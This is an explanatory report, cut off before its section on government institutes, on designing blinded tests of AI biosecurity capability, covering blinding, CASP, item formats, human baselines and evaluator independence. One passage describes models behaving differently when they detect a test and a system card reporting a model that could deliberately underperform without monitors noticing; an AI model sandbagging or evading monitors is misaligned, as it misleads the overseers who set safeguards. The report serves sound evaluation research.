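# Blinded evaluation of AI systems on biosecurity-relevant capabilities

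## What a blinded test of biological capability is

A blinded test of biological capability measures how well an AI system does biological work that matters for security. Certain facts are hidden from the parties so that they cannot bias the result. The evaluator is the organisation that holds the questions and runs the test. The developer, the organisation that trains the system, has not seen the questions. The markers do not know which system or human expert wrote each answer. Each question or task is called an item. The evaluator repeats the test in rounds because new AI systems keep arriving.

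The evaluator is trying to measure biosecurity-relevant capability, meaning an ability in biology that could help someone cause, or prevent, serious deliberate harm with a biological agent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reserves the term biosafety for accidents in legitimate research and uses biosecurity mainly for the deliberate or unauthorised making, acquiring or releasing of harmful agents. The definition includes prevention because much of biology is dual use, or useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. People who make live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen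 they want to stop.

### What hangs on the result

Developers run these tests because the results affect what they release and to whom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's assessments, its AI model Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities not available anywhere else. Anthropic therefore launched the model with very broad safeguards, meaning the trained refusals, filters and access rules that limit what a deployed system will help with. A filter sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay Fable 5's release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which cut this rerouting by about 85%, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that the company was working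 with the US government to set up a separate access programme for professional biologists.

Some developers set out in advance how a model's abilities will affect their decisions about it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies' thresholds for biology have converged on whether a model substantially helps non-experts.

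If the test overestimates a model's biological capability, drug researchers lose a useful tool for no good reason. Underestimating it is worse, because a dangerous model is then released with weak filters or none.

### Three kinds of study

Studies of AI and biology measure different things and are easily confused. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit, separates them most clearly. It describes a group that NTI convenes with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The group's members come from bodies that develop or conduct such studies in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. The group distinguishes capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies by what each measures.

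A capability evaluation measures performance on specified tasks to estimate what a model can do, either alone or with its tools and settings. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that evaluators can give to multiple models. Others are red-team exercises, in which people probe a model interactively as an attacker might. A high score shows that the system can do these tasks in the configuration tested. Configuration matters because, as NTI points out, setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" when "max" was available can change the score, and evaluators do not always report the setting.

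Low scores are harder to interpret. They help to rule out a capability only if the test could detect it and the elicitation was adequate. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, settings or extra training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. If the test or the elicitation was inadequate, a low score may reflect the evaluator's work rather than the model's ability.

Safeguard evaluations test whether the filters and refusals hold. If a model declines every hazardous question an evaluator asks, that is good evidence about the controls in that configuration but no evidence that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. That knowledge would become accessible if someone bypassed the controls or the developer loosened them. This is why, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, evaluators carry out many of the other studies after a model's final training but before the developer adds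 its mitigations.

An uplift study measures how much better people perform with AI than without it, a difference called uplift. The usual design is a controlled trial in which one group gets the AI system and the other gets, say, only an internet search. The result depends heavily on who takes part and what they have to do. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. They also cite a 2026 study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. Neither necessarily applies to other people or later models, and the laboratory result in particular may be out of date.

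None of the three directly measures biological risk. Estimating risk from a score requires a threat model that specifies the attacker, the deployment and the path to harm. It also requires evidence that the AI system removes or weakens an obstacle on that path, or makes the harm worse. A model that accurately reproduces textbook knowledge can add very little risk if the attacker still lacks materials, practical skill or a laboratory. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that biology does not allow an end-to-end test, because nobody can test a person actually building a bioweapon.

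### Who is blind, and to what

Blinding means keeping a party to the test from knowing something that could bias the result. Evaluators can blind the developer, the graders, the analysts and the model.

Developers should be blind to the items to prevent bias from contamination, which is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Contamination can happen without dishonesty, because developers gather enormous quantities of text that may include the items. Suppose a model can solve half the items on a 200-item test without having seen them. If 40 of the items were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right, it will score 59% instead of 50%.

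Graders' expectations can bias their scores. This hardly matters when an item has one correct letter, but free-written answers require judgement, and knowing which model wrote an answer can sway it. A grader who has heard that the new model is brilliant might give its vague answer the benefit of the doubt, then mark down the same answer from last year's model.

After the marking, analysts still have to decide which items were faulty, how to count refusals and which runs to discard. If they can see which model is which, they may unintentionally favour the result they expect. For example, an analyst who expects a new model to beat an old one may look for faulty items only if the new model scores lower. A simple remedy is for someone else to replace the models' names with codes, and for the analysts to settle their decisions before they learn what the codes stand for.

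In the fourth form, the AI system itself is blinded, so that it cannot tell it is being tested. A model may behave differently when it has signs of a test, and the results then may not reflect its ordinary behaviour. For example, it might answer a question in full when the question looks like a scientist's everyday request, but give a thin answer when the same question appears in an obvious list of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of the company's alignment tests. It also reports that the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. The researchers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this is no evidence that it underperforms unprompted, but an evaluator could not count on catching it if it did.

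Blinding the model is always a matter of degree. An evaluator can withhold a file from a developer, but a model has to read an item to answer it, and the item may reveal what the evaluator is trying to hide.

### The precedent of CASP

Biologists have run a blinded test of prediction methods, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), every two years since 1994. Contestants receive a protein's amino acid sequence and predict the three-dimensional shape it folds into. Before CASP, researchers typically checked their methods against shapes that had already been published. According to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, that practice risks biasing predictions towards the known results even when researchers are careful.

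CASP's organisers avoided this problem by using unpublished answers. Laboratories that work out protein shapes by experiment offer structures they have just solved or expect to solve soon. CASP asks them to keep the data out of papers, preprints, databases and conference materials until the predictions are in, and in return invites them to co-author an article in a journal issue on the round. Over sixteen rounds, the laboratories supplied 1,300 targets, CASP's word for items.

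Keeping the structures secret took some work, as *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) shows for the seventh round. The organisers released 104 sequences and obtained details of 102 structures. They cancelled four targets because information had come out early, and the assessors rejected three more for poor quality, which left 95. Leaks had been a problem in the previous round, so human teams now usually had three weeks to answer and automatic servers had 48 hours. The largest suppliers of structures also agreed that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, would hold their structures for three weeks before release.

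Independent assessors do the judging. CASP publishes their names, bars them from competing in the parts that they assess, and forbids contestants to contact them directly. Much of the marking is arithmetic. The standard score for single proteins, GDT_TS, is the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here P1 is the percentage of the protein's amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their position in the experimental structure, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A score of 100 means that every amino acid lies within 1 ångström. For the hardest targets, though, the assessors of the seventh round still had to inspect the predictions by eye to get a final ranking, and a famous team's name might have swayed them. The organisers hid the teams' identities until the assessors had presented their results to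 one another. Because CASP's assessors both grade and rank the predictions, hiding the identities blinded both the graders and the analysts.

CASP's rules proved useful in 2020, when Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold2. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median of the best scores in that round was above 90 and concludes that the system largely solved the problem for single proteins. Many people would have doubted so large a claim if it had come from the company's press office. But the contestants could not have looked up the answers, outsiders scored the predictions, and anyone could repeat the comparison once the structures were public. CASP's results are also more credible because it reports failures, such as the 2024 finding that deep learning methods for RNA did no better than traditional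 ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

CASP's targets become public after each round, so outsiders can check the scoring. This does little harm to CASP, because the next round uses new proteins. Hazardous biology questions cannot be released in the same way, because a good question published with its answer may help someone do harm, a risk known as an information hazard. Outsiders therefore have to trust the evaluator much more. They cannot even check the answer key, which usually comes from experts, who are sometimes wrong, rather than from an experiment as in CASP. An evaluator who has paid experts to write good questions will also want to reuse them, so a leak in one round can spoil later rounds.

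The contestants' motives differ too. Everyone in CASP wants a high score, which can bring good publicity. After the 2026 round, Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories. A high score on a biosecurity test leads to filters, restricted access and perhaps a delayed release. Developers still have some reason to do well, since they would like biologists as customers, but they may not try as hard as a CASP team does.

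*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that CASP also takes marks away from teams for targets they skip, which gives anyone who wants to win a reason to attempt them all. In a biosecurity test, the same rule would not motivate a developer content with a low score, and it would make a model's refusals look like ignorance. A poor result in CASP nearly always means a poor method, but in a biosecurity test it may mean that a capable model refused or that nobody tried very hard to draw out what it could do.

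### What a periodic test has to get right

An evaluator who plans to repeat such a test must get four things right, and the first is valid measurement. The items must test abilities that would matter to an attacker or a defender, which a quiz on textbook facts may not do, even if its results are perfectly repeatable. The scores should also stay about the same when the evaluator repeats the run or uses another grader.

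The test must also still detect differences in capability as models improve. A test is saturated when scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer tells models apart. This happened in CASP, where scores for single proteins barely changed between 2022 and 2024, probably because they had reached the limit set by experimental error. The organisers now look for harder targets, and as a rule of thumb they consider a protein not worth including if AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, already models it well. Scores on a saturated biosecurity test would barely rise even if the next model were much more capable.

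Keeping test items secret keeps hazardous material out of circulation and the answers out of training data, where they could distort the results. The AITE programme described in NIST's *AITE Overview* tests models on unreleased data in a sealed environment for the second reason.

The remaining requirement is that reports be usable, which secrecy makes harder. The NTI group plans a shared template for them. A percentage alone is of little use to someone deciding whether to release a model. They also need to know which version the evaluator tested, with what tools and safeguards, how uncertain the score is, and how human experts did on the same items. The report has to provide all this without revealing the items.

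## Choosing the capabilities to test and writing the tasks

A test's usefulness depends largely on choices the evaluator makes before writing any items. The evaluator specifies an attacker and identifies the bottleneck, which is whatever currently stops that attacker. The evaluator then chooses a capability that would remove the bottleneck and a harmless task that requires the same capability, known as a proxy task. Before testing any model, the evaluator also writes down which scores would confirm the concern and which would dismiss it.

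In one hypothetical case, the attacker has passed a single university course in biology. Experiments often fail and beginners usually cannot tell why, so diagnosing failures is the bottleneck. A model that could find the fault from lab notes and photographs would remove that bottleneck. For the proxy task, the evaluator collects records of failed experiments on harmless organisms from the scientists who ran them, and asks the model what went wrong.

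### Attackers and bottlenecks

A state weapons programme and a small extremist cell need different kinds of help from a model. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, point out that a state already has trained scientists, who would ask about cutting-edge techniques, while the cell would ask basic questions about obtaining any agent at all. They argue that earlier benchmarks neglected low-skilled attackers, who are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model because they start with less.

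Anthropic's thresholds also depend on the user's expertise. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse the right biology questions, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.8 as plausibly able to help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons, but the model stayed below the company's threshold for helping experts pursue novel ones. A report that a model is or is not "dangerous" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of user.

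Even "novice" is too vague to design a test around. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines a biology novice as someone who has completed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics but has not finished a degree in the life sciences. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It also counts only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, wrote these limits for a study with human participants. The limits are just as useful to someone writing test items, who otherwise has to guess which steps the attacker would find hard.

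The evaluator can locate the bottleneck by going through the stages of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum lists six: ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification of the harm. A test of the wrong stage can be hard and expensive yet irrelevant. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that models already score near the maximum on questions measuring their help with ideation, while their measured help across the whole chain of stages remains low and uncertain. A developer would therefore learn very little from another few hundred ideation questions.

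Ackerman and colleagues also warn against collecting questions without tying them to particular tasks. Suppose a model fails 75% of a test's questions on practical know-how, but its correct answers to the other 25% together explain how to complete one dangerous task. The average score would look reassuring even though the model was unsafe. A test can also overstate progress. If 20 questions all depend on one skill, a small improvement in that skill looks like 20 separate improvements.

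Their remedy is a five-level hierarchy. It divides broad categories of activity into elements, elements into tasks, tasks into the queries an attacker might need to answer, and queries into the exact prompts for the model. An evaluator can then trace any prompt back to its purpose and add up scores by task rather than across all prompts. The hierarchy can also include obstacles outside biology, such as keeping an operation secret. The first version covers only bacterial threats. The paper also acknowledges a weakness common to every threat model in the field, which is that nobody who builds these benchmarks has, as far as its authors know, ever planned or carried out a biological attack.

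### Which capabilities come first

There are far more capabilities than anyone can test. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a PLOS Computational Biology paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, proposes starting with capabilities that could help someone cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants, because a transmissible agent keeps spreading after its release. Toxins and non-transmissible pathogens can kill many people, but the damage is self-limiting. Ordinary laboratory safety gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents.

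Pannu and colleagues also want AI evaluators to organise tests by capability rather than by pathogen. Governments have long regulated lists of named organisms. Everyone can tell what is on a list, but biotechnology increasingly moves parts and traits from one organism to another, so a list misses new combinations and gives a false sense of security. Reviewers of risky laboratory research have likewise been moving towards judging experiments by the properties they would produce, whatever organism they start from.

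Asking about a capability also makes the items safer to write, because the question can often use a harmless organism, whereas one about a named pathogen necessarily contains hazardous material. Practice is mixed, though. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers before release, has one test on general molecular biology methods and another on work with a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying.

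An evaluator can use the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy to choose which kind of ability to test. It has four domains. Scientific knowledge covers facts and concepts, and scientific reasoning covers multi-step research work such as reviewing literature or interpreting a figure. Hazardous biological knowledge is detailed know-how for a particular step in creating a threat, including how to fix that step when it goes wrong. Automated processes covers what a model can carry out by itself. For the invented beginner above, the evaluator would want items on hazardous biological knowledge and perhaps automated processes. Scientific knowledge items are the easiest to write, which is probably why there are so many of them.

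### Harmless stand-ins

Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify*. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous. For example, a proxy might require the model to write a program for a routine design job. If a free website does the same job, an attacker can still use a model that programs badly.

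Passing a proxy that tests a necessary condition shows that one obstacle is gone, but the attacker may face several more.

Making a task harmless can also change what it measures. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests a statistical check in which researchers describe tasks along a set of dimensions and calculate how similar they are. Before applying a harmless proxy's results to more distant tasks, they would have to show that it predicts performance on similar ones. The paper's example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction. This is a lenient threshold, as it can leave almost three-quarters of the variation in performance unexplained. The check is still better than relying on an expert's impression that two tasks are alike, but it cannot include the tasks of greatest concern, because nobody may run them.

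### What a score will mean

Evaluators should fix the decision rule before they see results, because several reasonable rules can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, people wrote plans with a model's help, and in every domain the quality of instruction in some plans reached expert level. Only the radiological domain met the stricter measure of material uplift, which required a meaningful and statistically significant gain over public tools. Evaluators who chose the measure after seeing these results could have reported either an alarming result or, for biology, a reassuring one.

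A usable rule has two thresholds because many scores are inconclusive. To use invented numbers, an evaluator might dismiss the concern if a model scores below 10%, confirm it above 40%, and run further tests for anything in between, with strong safeguards in the meantime. The lower threshold should leave a margin for the next model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes setting the pass mark to indicate that a model is still some distance short of the dangerous level, measured in computing power or months. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro has been in the middle range because, according to *BioTIER*, it reached the company's alert threshold but stayed below its Critical Capability Level.

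The rule also has to make sense on the test's scale. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found a puzzling threshold in Anthropic's account of a trial with Claude Opus 4. People with only the internet had scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but the published account did not give its range, so outsiders could not tell how close the model had come to the threshold.

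The lower line is harder to justify than the upper one, because an insensitive test also produces low scores. Some more invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the capability, and that models without it score low 95% of the time. If the test is sensitive, a capable model scores low only 10% of the time. A low score then brings the chance that the model is capable down to about 4%:

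(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.04

Now suppose that off-target items or poor prompts make a capable model score low 60% of the time. A low score then reduces the chance that the model is capable only to about 21%. The evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the test has these flaws.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), written for cyber attacks, counts a proxy as adequate only if failure to reach the threshold implies that the risk is of no concern. One way to check a test's sensitivity is to give it to people who can certainly do the job. If they fail, a model's failure is little evidence that it lacks the capability. This check raises doubts about some of the best tests in the field.

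### Formats for items

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, but also the weakest. The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 1,273 questions with four options each. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed every question that three language models could answer correctly from the options alone, which left 868. A model could therefore get nearly a third of the original questions right by spotting which option looks correct.

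Multiple-response questions, in which the model must select all the correct statements from a list and no others, are much harder to guess. Five statements allow 32 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options. Marking is still automatic. The drawback is that one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. For example, a hypothetical expert who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). A model can therefore score low in this format despite knowing a fair amount.

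Open answers show whether a model can produce a solution rather than recognise one, which is closer to what an attacker would need. Graders mark these answers against a rubric, a list of points that an answer should contain. A good rubric also lists points that an answer must not contain, since otherwise a model could name every possible cause of a failed experiment and get the mark for the right one. Rubrics take a lot of work. For LifeSciBench, a set of 750 research tasks, OpenAI used 173 scientist contributors and 453 expert reviewers, and the tasks have 19,020 criteria in total, or about 25 each.

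In an agent task, the model receives a goal and software tools and has to deliver a finished product, such as a working program or a design file. This tests whether it can complete a whole job, including noticing its own mistakes. A program can often check the product against a specification, without a grader's judgement. For GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI generates the data for the problems, so it knows the correct results in advance. OpenAI says this avoids the tendency of rubric scores to vary with an answer's length and with the model that marks it. Relying on a program to check the product narrows the range of subjects, because it can check only what somebody can specify exactly. A model may also fail an agent task because a tool is hard to use, rather than because the model is weak at biology.

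The best format depends on the bottleneck, and developers use a mix. OpenAI's tests for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for the life sciences, include open questions on fixing laboratory procedures, closed questions on hazardous knowledge and multiple-response questions on virology.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) around one bottleneck, troubleshooting failed experiments. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that much of the knowledge needed to fix an experiment is shared in lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than in textbooks. A beginner is also likely to lack this kind of help.

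SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at an academic conference. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. The 68 experts submitted over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experimental situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods, which would have tested little knowledge of virology, and a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous.

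Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the writers did not know who the reviewers were. Next, non-experts tried to answer the questions using web search. SecureBio discarded the questions they could answer, because an attacker could find those answers without AI. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 in text only. More than a third of the submissions had been removed, so the budget for a new test may need to allow for similar losses.

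For comparison, SecureBio had virologists answer questions chosen to match the specialities they had declared. They averaged 22.1%.

SecureBio's explanation is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts are worse than expected at identifying the consensus. This is plausible, but other causes may contribute. All-or-nothing marking would lower a knowledgeable person's score, as in the example of the five statements, and some answers in the key may be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models' answers consistently differed from the key.

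Whatever the cause, the virologists' low score limits how far VCT can rule a capability out. A model that scored 20% would be about level with practising virologists, who are evidently competent in their field. Ho and Berg regard poor scores on such benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but on VCT a score would have to be well below the virologists' to dismiss the concern.

High VCT scores also need careful interpretation. VCT measures whether a model can give advice that normally takes years to acquire, which is a good proxy for one obstacle. It does not measure how hazardous the model is, because it covers standard methods that scientists use every day for beneficial work. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative than WMDP, whose questions often remind them of a science quiz.

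### Rare expertise and finished work

World Class Bio, also from SecureBio, has 96 open questions that test knowledge only a handful of specialists have, in areas such as experimental design and inference from one species to another. SecureBio marks the answers against lists of points they must and must not include. Ben Mueller of SecureBio and a departing colleague, Seth Donoughe, report in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that experts score under 15%, partly because success often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to find. The test is meant to detect when a model could stand in for such a specialist, which bears on Anthropic's question about experts and novel weapons. It has little relevance to novices, who may not need such rare knowledge, so a low score would be no reason to worry less about them.

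The test has also grown. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a version with 70 questions, so a score from 2025 and a later one may come from different versions.

SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests whether AI agents can complete tasks rather than just answer questions. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) argue that tests for agents should, among other things, let models use realistic tools, correspond to steps along a path to harm, use reproducible scoring and include a precisely described human baseline. Their benchmark has three tasks that combine biology with programming. In one, the agent designs DNA fragments to a specification. In another, it writes instructions for a laboratory robot. The third is a dual-use sequence design problem whose prompt the paper withholds. Programs score the work and give partial credit for each criterion the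 agent meets.

Eight models attempted each task ten times. The paper reports that all eight beat the median expert on all three tasks, counting only the attempts they did not refuse. On the most sensitive task, three models refused every time and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time, so the result for that task comes mainly from the other four. The models did better on the two tasks with well-documented methods than on the dual-use one, which has no published procedure and needs some invention.

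The researchers also compared the simulated robot task, which was a proxy, with the same kind of work on a real robot. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high photographs of the robot's deck and told it where the materials were, and the model wrote the instructions. A human assistant ran them and passed any error messages back. In all three experiments the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence. The success rate was higher than in simulation, so the proxy had understated what the model could do. This was probably because the model did not always check its work in simulation, whereas in the laboratory it kept correcting the instructions until they ran.

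### Building a human baseline

Readers can't interpret a model's score of 50% without knowing how people would score on the same test. To build a human baseline, an evaluator defines "expert", recruits people who fit the definition, and gives them the same items under stated conditions. The evaluator should then compare the model with each expert on only the questions that expert answered, as SecureBio did for VCT.

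ABC-Bench specifies its human baseline unusually well. The experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of hands-on molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. Liu and colleagues checked their CVs, allowed them up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each task they finished. They forbade AI help and used screenshots and comparisons with model-written answers to enforce the ban. The experts worked 175 hours in total.

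Few experts attempted each task. Twelve did the DNA design task and averaged 33%, 13 did the dual-use task and averaged 22%, and nine did the robot task and averaged 20%. The standard error for the DNA design task was 12 percentage points, so the true average for experts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Percentiles are even cruder, since overtaking one more of the nine experts on the robot task moves a model up by 11 points.

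The conditions also favoured the models. Biologists normally design DNA fragments with a design tool or by hand rather than by writing a program, and several experts lost marks through programming errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understated what the experts could do, and recommend letting people use their usual tools in future. A biologist who fails the fragment task as set might do the same job easily at work. People can therefore reach the goal without programming the answer, and a model that failed the task might still be able to help them.

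Another problem is that the experts' pay depended on "reasonable effort", a much weaker incentive than a scientist has in a real project, let alone an attacker. Liu and colleagues think feedback after the first task would have improved later scores, because people would have spent less time reading and more time checking.

Busy specialists seldom answer a whole test, and an average over a few questions is mostly noise. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 before its release, the model outscored every expert on World Class Bio except one, who had answered only two questions. Chance alone can produce such a result. If an expert has a 15% chance of getting any question right and there is no partial credit, the probability of scoring at least 50% on two questions is 28%.

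Evaluators also disagree on which expert score to report. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives the 80th-percentile expert's score for one test (54%) and the average expert's for another (22%). For a third, it scores the answer that most experts chose for each question, which gives 80%. A model can be "above expert level" by the second standard and far below it by the third. Most of these faults lower the baseline, which makes models look more impressive than they are. A developer that wants to be cautious may accept that, but it is a problem for anyone comparing two tests.

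### Biological AI models

Biological AI models are of interest as well as language models. They learn from data such as protein structures and DNA sequences, and predict how biological molecules behave or design new ones. Most cannot answer a question in English, so a question bank is useless for testing them. Pannu and colleagues recommend computational tasks suited to each type of model. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, adapted an existing protein-prediction benchmark for their biosecurity tests.

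Designs are harder to test than predictions. Someone usually has to make a new protein to learn whether it works, and making a dangerous one would risk an accident. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which test the same capability with a harmless design task.

Predictions allow a cleaner solution, the one that CASP uses for protein shapes: unpublished laboratory measurements serve as the answers. For example, a laboratory might make several hundred variants of a harmless protein and measure how stable each one is. The evaluator gives the model the sequences and compares its ranking with the measured one, perhaps by Spearman's rank correlation:

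ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's predicted and measured ranks. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. For example, if a model ranks five variants but swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, four variants are each off by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. As in CASP, the answers cannot be in the training data.

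Most existing benchmarks lack this protection. *BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) has 111 tasks in which AI agents interpret real laboratory data on viruses, bacteria and toxins, a skill that defenders need in an outbreak. A program marks every answer. The data come from published studies, which a model may have seen in training. The availability of data also shaped what the tasks cover, and 37 of the 56 virus tasks concern coronaviruses or influenza A.

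The benchmark does show that automatically marked questions need not be trivial. In one task, an agent has to decide whether a new variant of the Covid virus escapes a candidate antibody. The measurements conflict, and the correct answer is to wait for another experiment, but nearly every agent rejected the antibody.

Unpublished results can also test language models. During SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, the model received a research aim and a set of samples, and proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. It then correctly interpreted two figures from that study. This was one informal trial, but such tests could stay useful for longer than expert-written questions. Donoughe argues that once models outperform the best scientists, nobody will be able to write a reliable answer key, but experiments will still show whether a prediction is correct. They cannot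 show whether a new theory or research direction is any good, and he concedes that these are the most consequential kind of science.

Some newer tests involve both language models and biological AI tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes ReproBAIT, in which a language model has to rebuild a biological AI tool from its published scientific paper. If a model can do this, keeping such a tool private offers less protection once the paper is out.

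### Hands and equipment

In mid-2025 Ho and Berg looked at eight developers, four of which had released no information about whether they ran tests of this kind. They criticized the tests reported by the other four for leaving out much of the physical world. Some laboratory skill is manual and learned by practice, so a text question can hardly measure it. The tests also barely covered getting access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to do unnoticed. Some questions were also artificial. In one popular set, the model had to find errors that the writers had inserted into public laboratory procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct versions. Ho and Berg concluded that high scores were very ambiguous, but also that the danger was plausible enough to justify Anthropic's stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

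Troubleshooting questions can test some unwritten knowledge, because much of it concerns what to try next rather than manual skill, and a model can put that into words. SecureBio adds that VCT covers the problems on which virologists think a person is most likely to fail without experienced guidance. Donoughe says that scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and the difficulty of writing down what they know. He ran the group that builds these tests, so he is not a neutral judge, but the non-expert screening and the low expert scores on VCT give his view some support. Ho and Berg themselves doubt that manual skill matters as much as the strongest sceptics think.

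Agent tasks narrow the gap further, and the robot experiment in ABC-Bench is the best evidence for this because it produced real DNA. But the procedure was routine and used a commercial kit, in a working laboratory with a person on hand. Someone without the robot or the materials could not have completed it.

Asking people to write a plan does not show what they could do in a laboratory either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 participants used AI models to help them plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a bioweapon. Beam's developers admit that the trial did not assess laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to equipment, and could not show whether the plans would work. Trials that put novices in a laboratory test manual skill directly, but they are slow and expensive. Ho and Berg suggest running them periodically, perhaps every six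 months, instead of for every new model.

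## Deciding who runs the tests, with what access, and how often

The developer, an outside body such as SecureBio or RAND, or a government institute can run the tests. They differ in what they can see of the model, whom they depend on, and what they may publish.

The developer has the most access to the model. It holds the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. It can make a version without refusals and test models it never releases. But a developer cannot be blind to test items it holds. It could give the items to a separate team and forbid that team to talk to the people who train models. This would make accidental contamination less likely, though outsiders would have to trust that the developer kept the teams apart. The developer also decides what to publish about a test that might delay its own product.

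### Outside evaluators

An outside body can keep its test items from every developer and build expertise that an AI company lacks, as SecureBio has in biology. In the *Canary* project, RAND's policy researchers work with METR, which tests how well AI systems act on their own, to study the risks of new systems before release.

Outside evaluators see only what the developer shows them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship with no uniform rules, and a company that dislikes an evaluator can restrict its access or stop using it.

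Funding is the other problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Charitable funding avoids this, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and too small. The article proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator could then displease one developer without losing its income, although it would still depend on the industry as a whole.

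What an outside evaluator may publish depends on its contract. SecureBio reserves the right to issue its own report alongside the developer's.

### Government institutes

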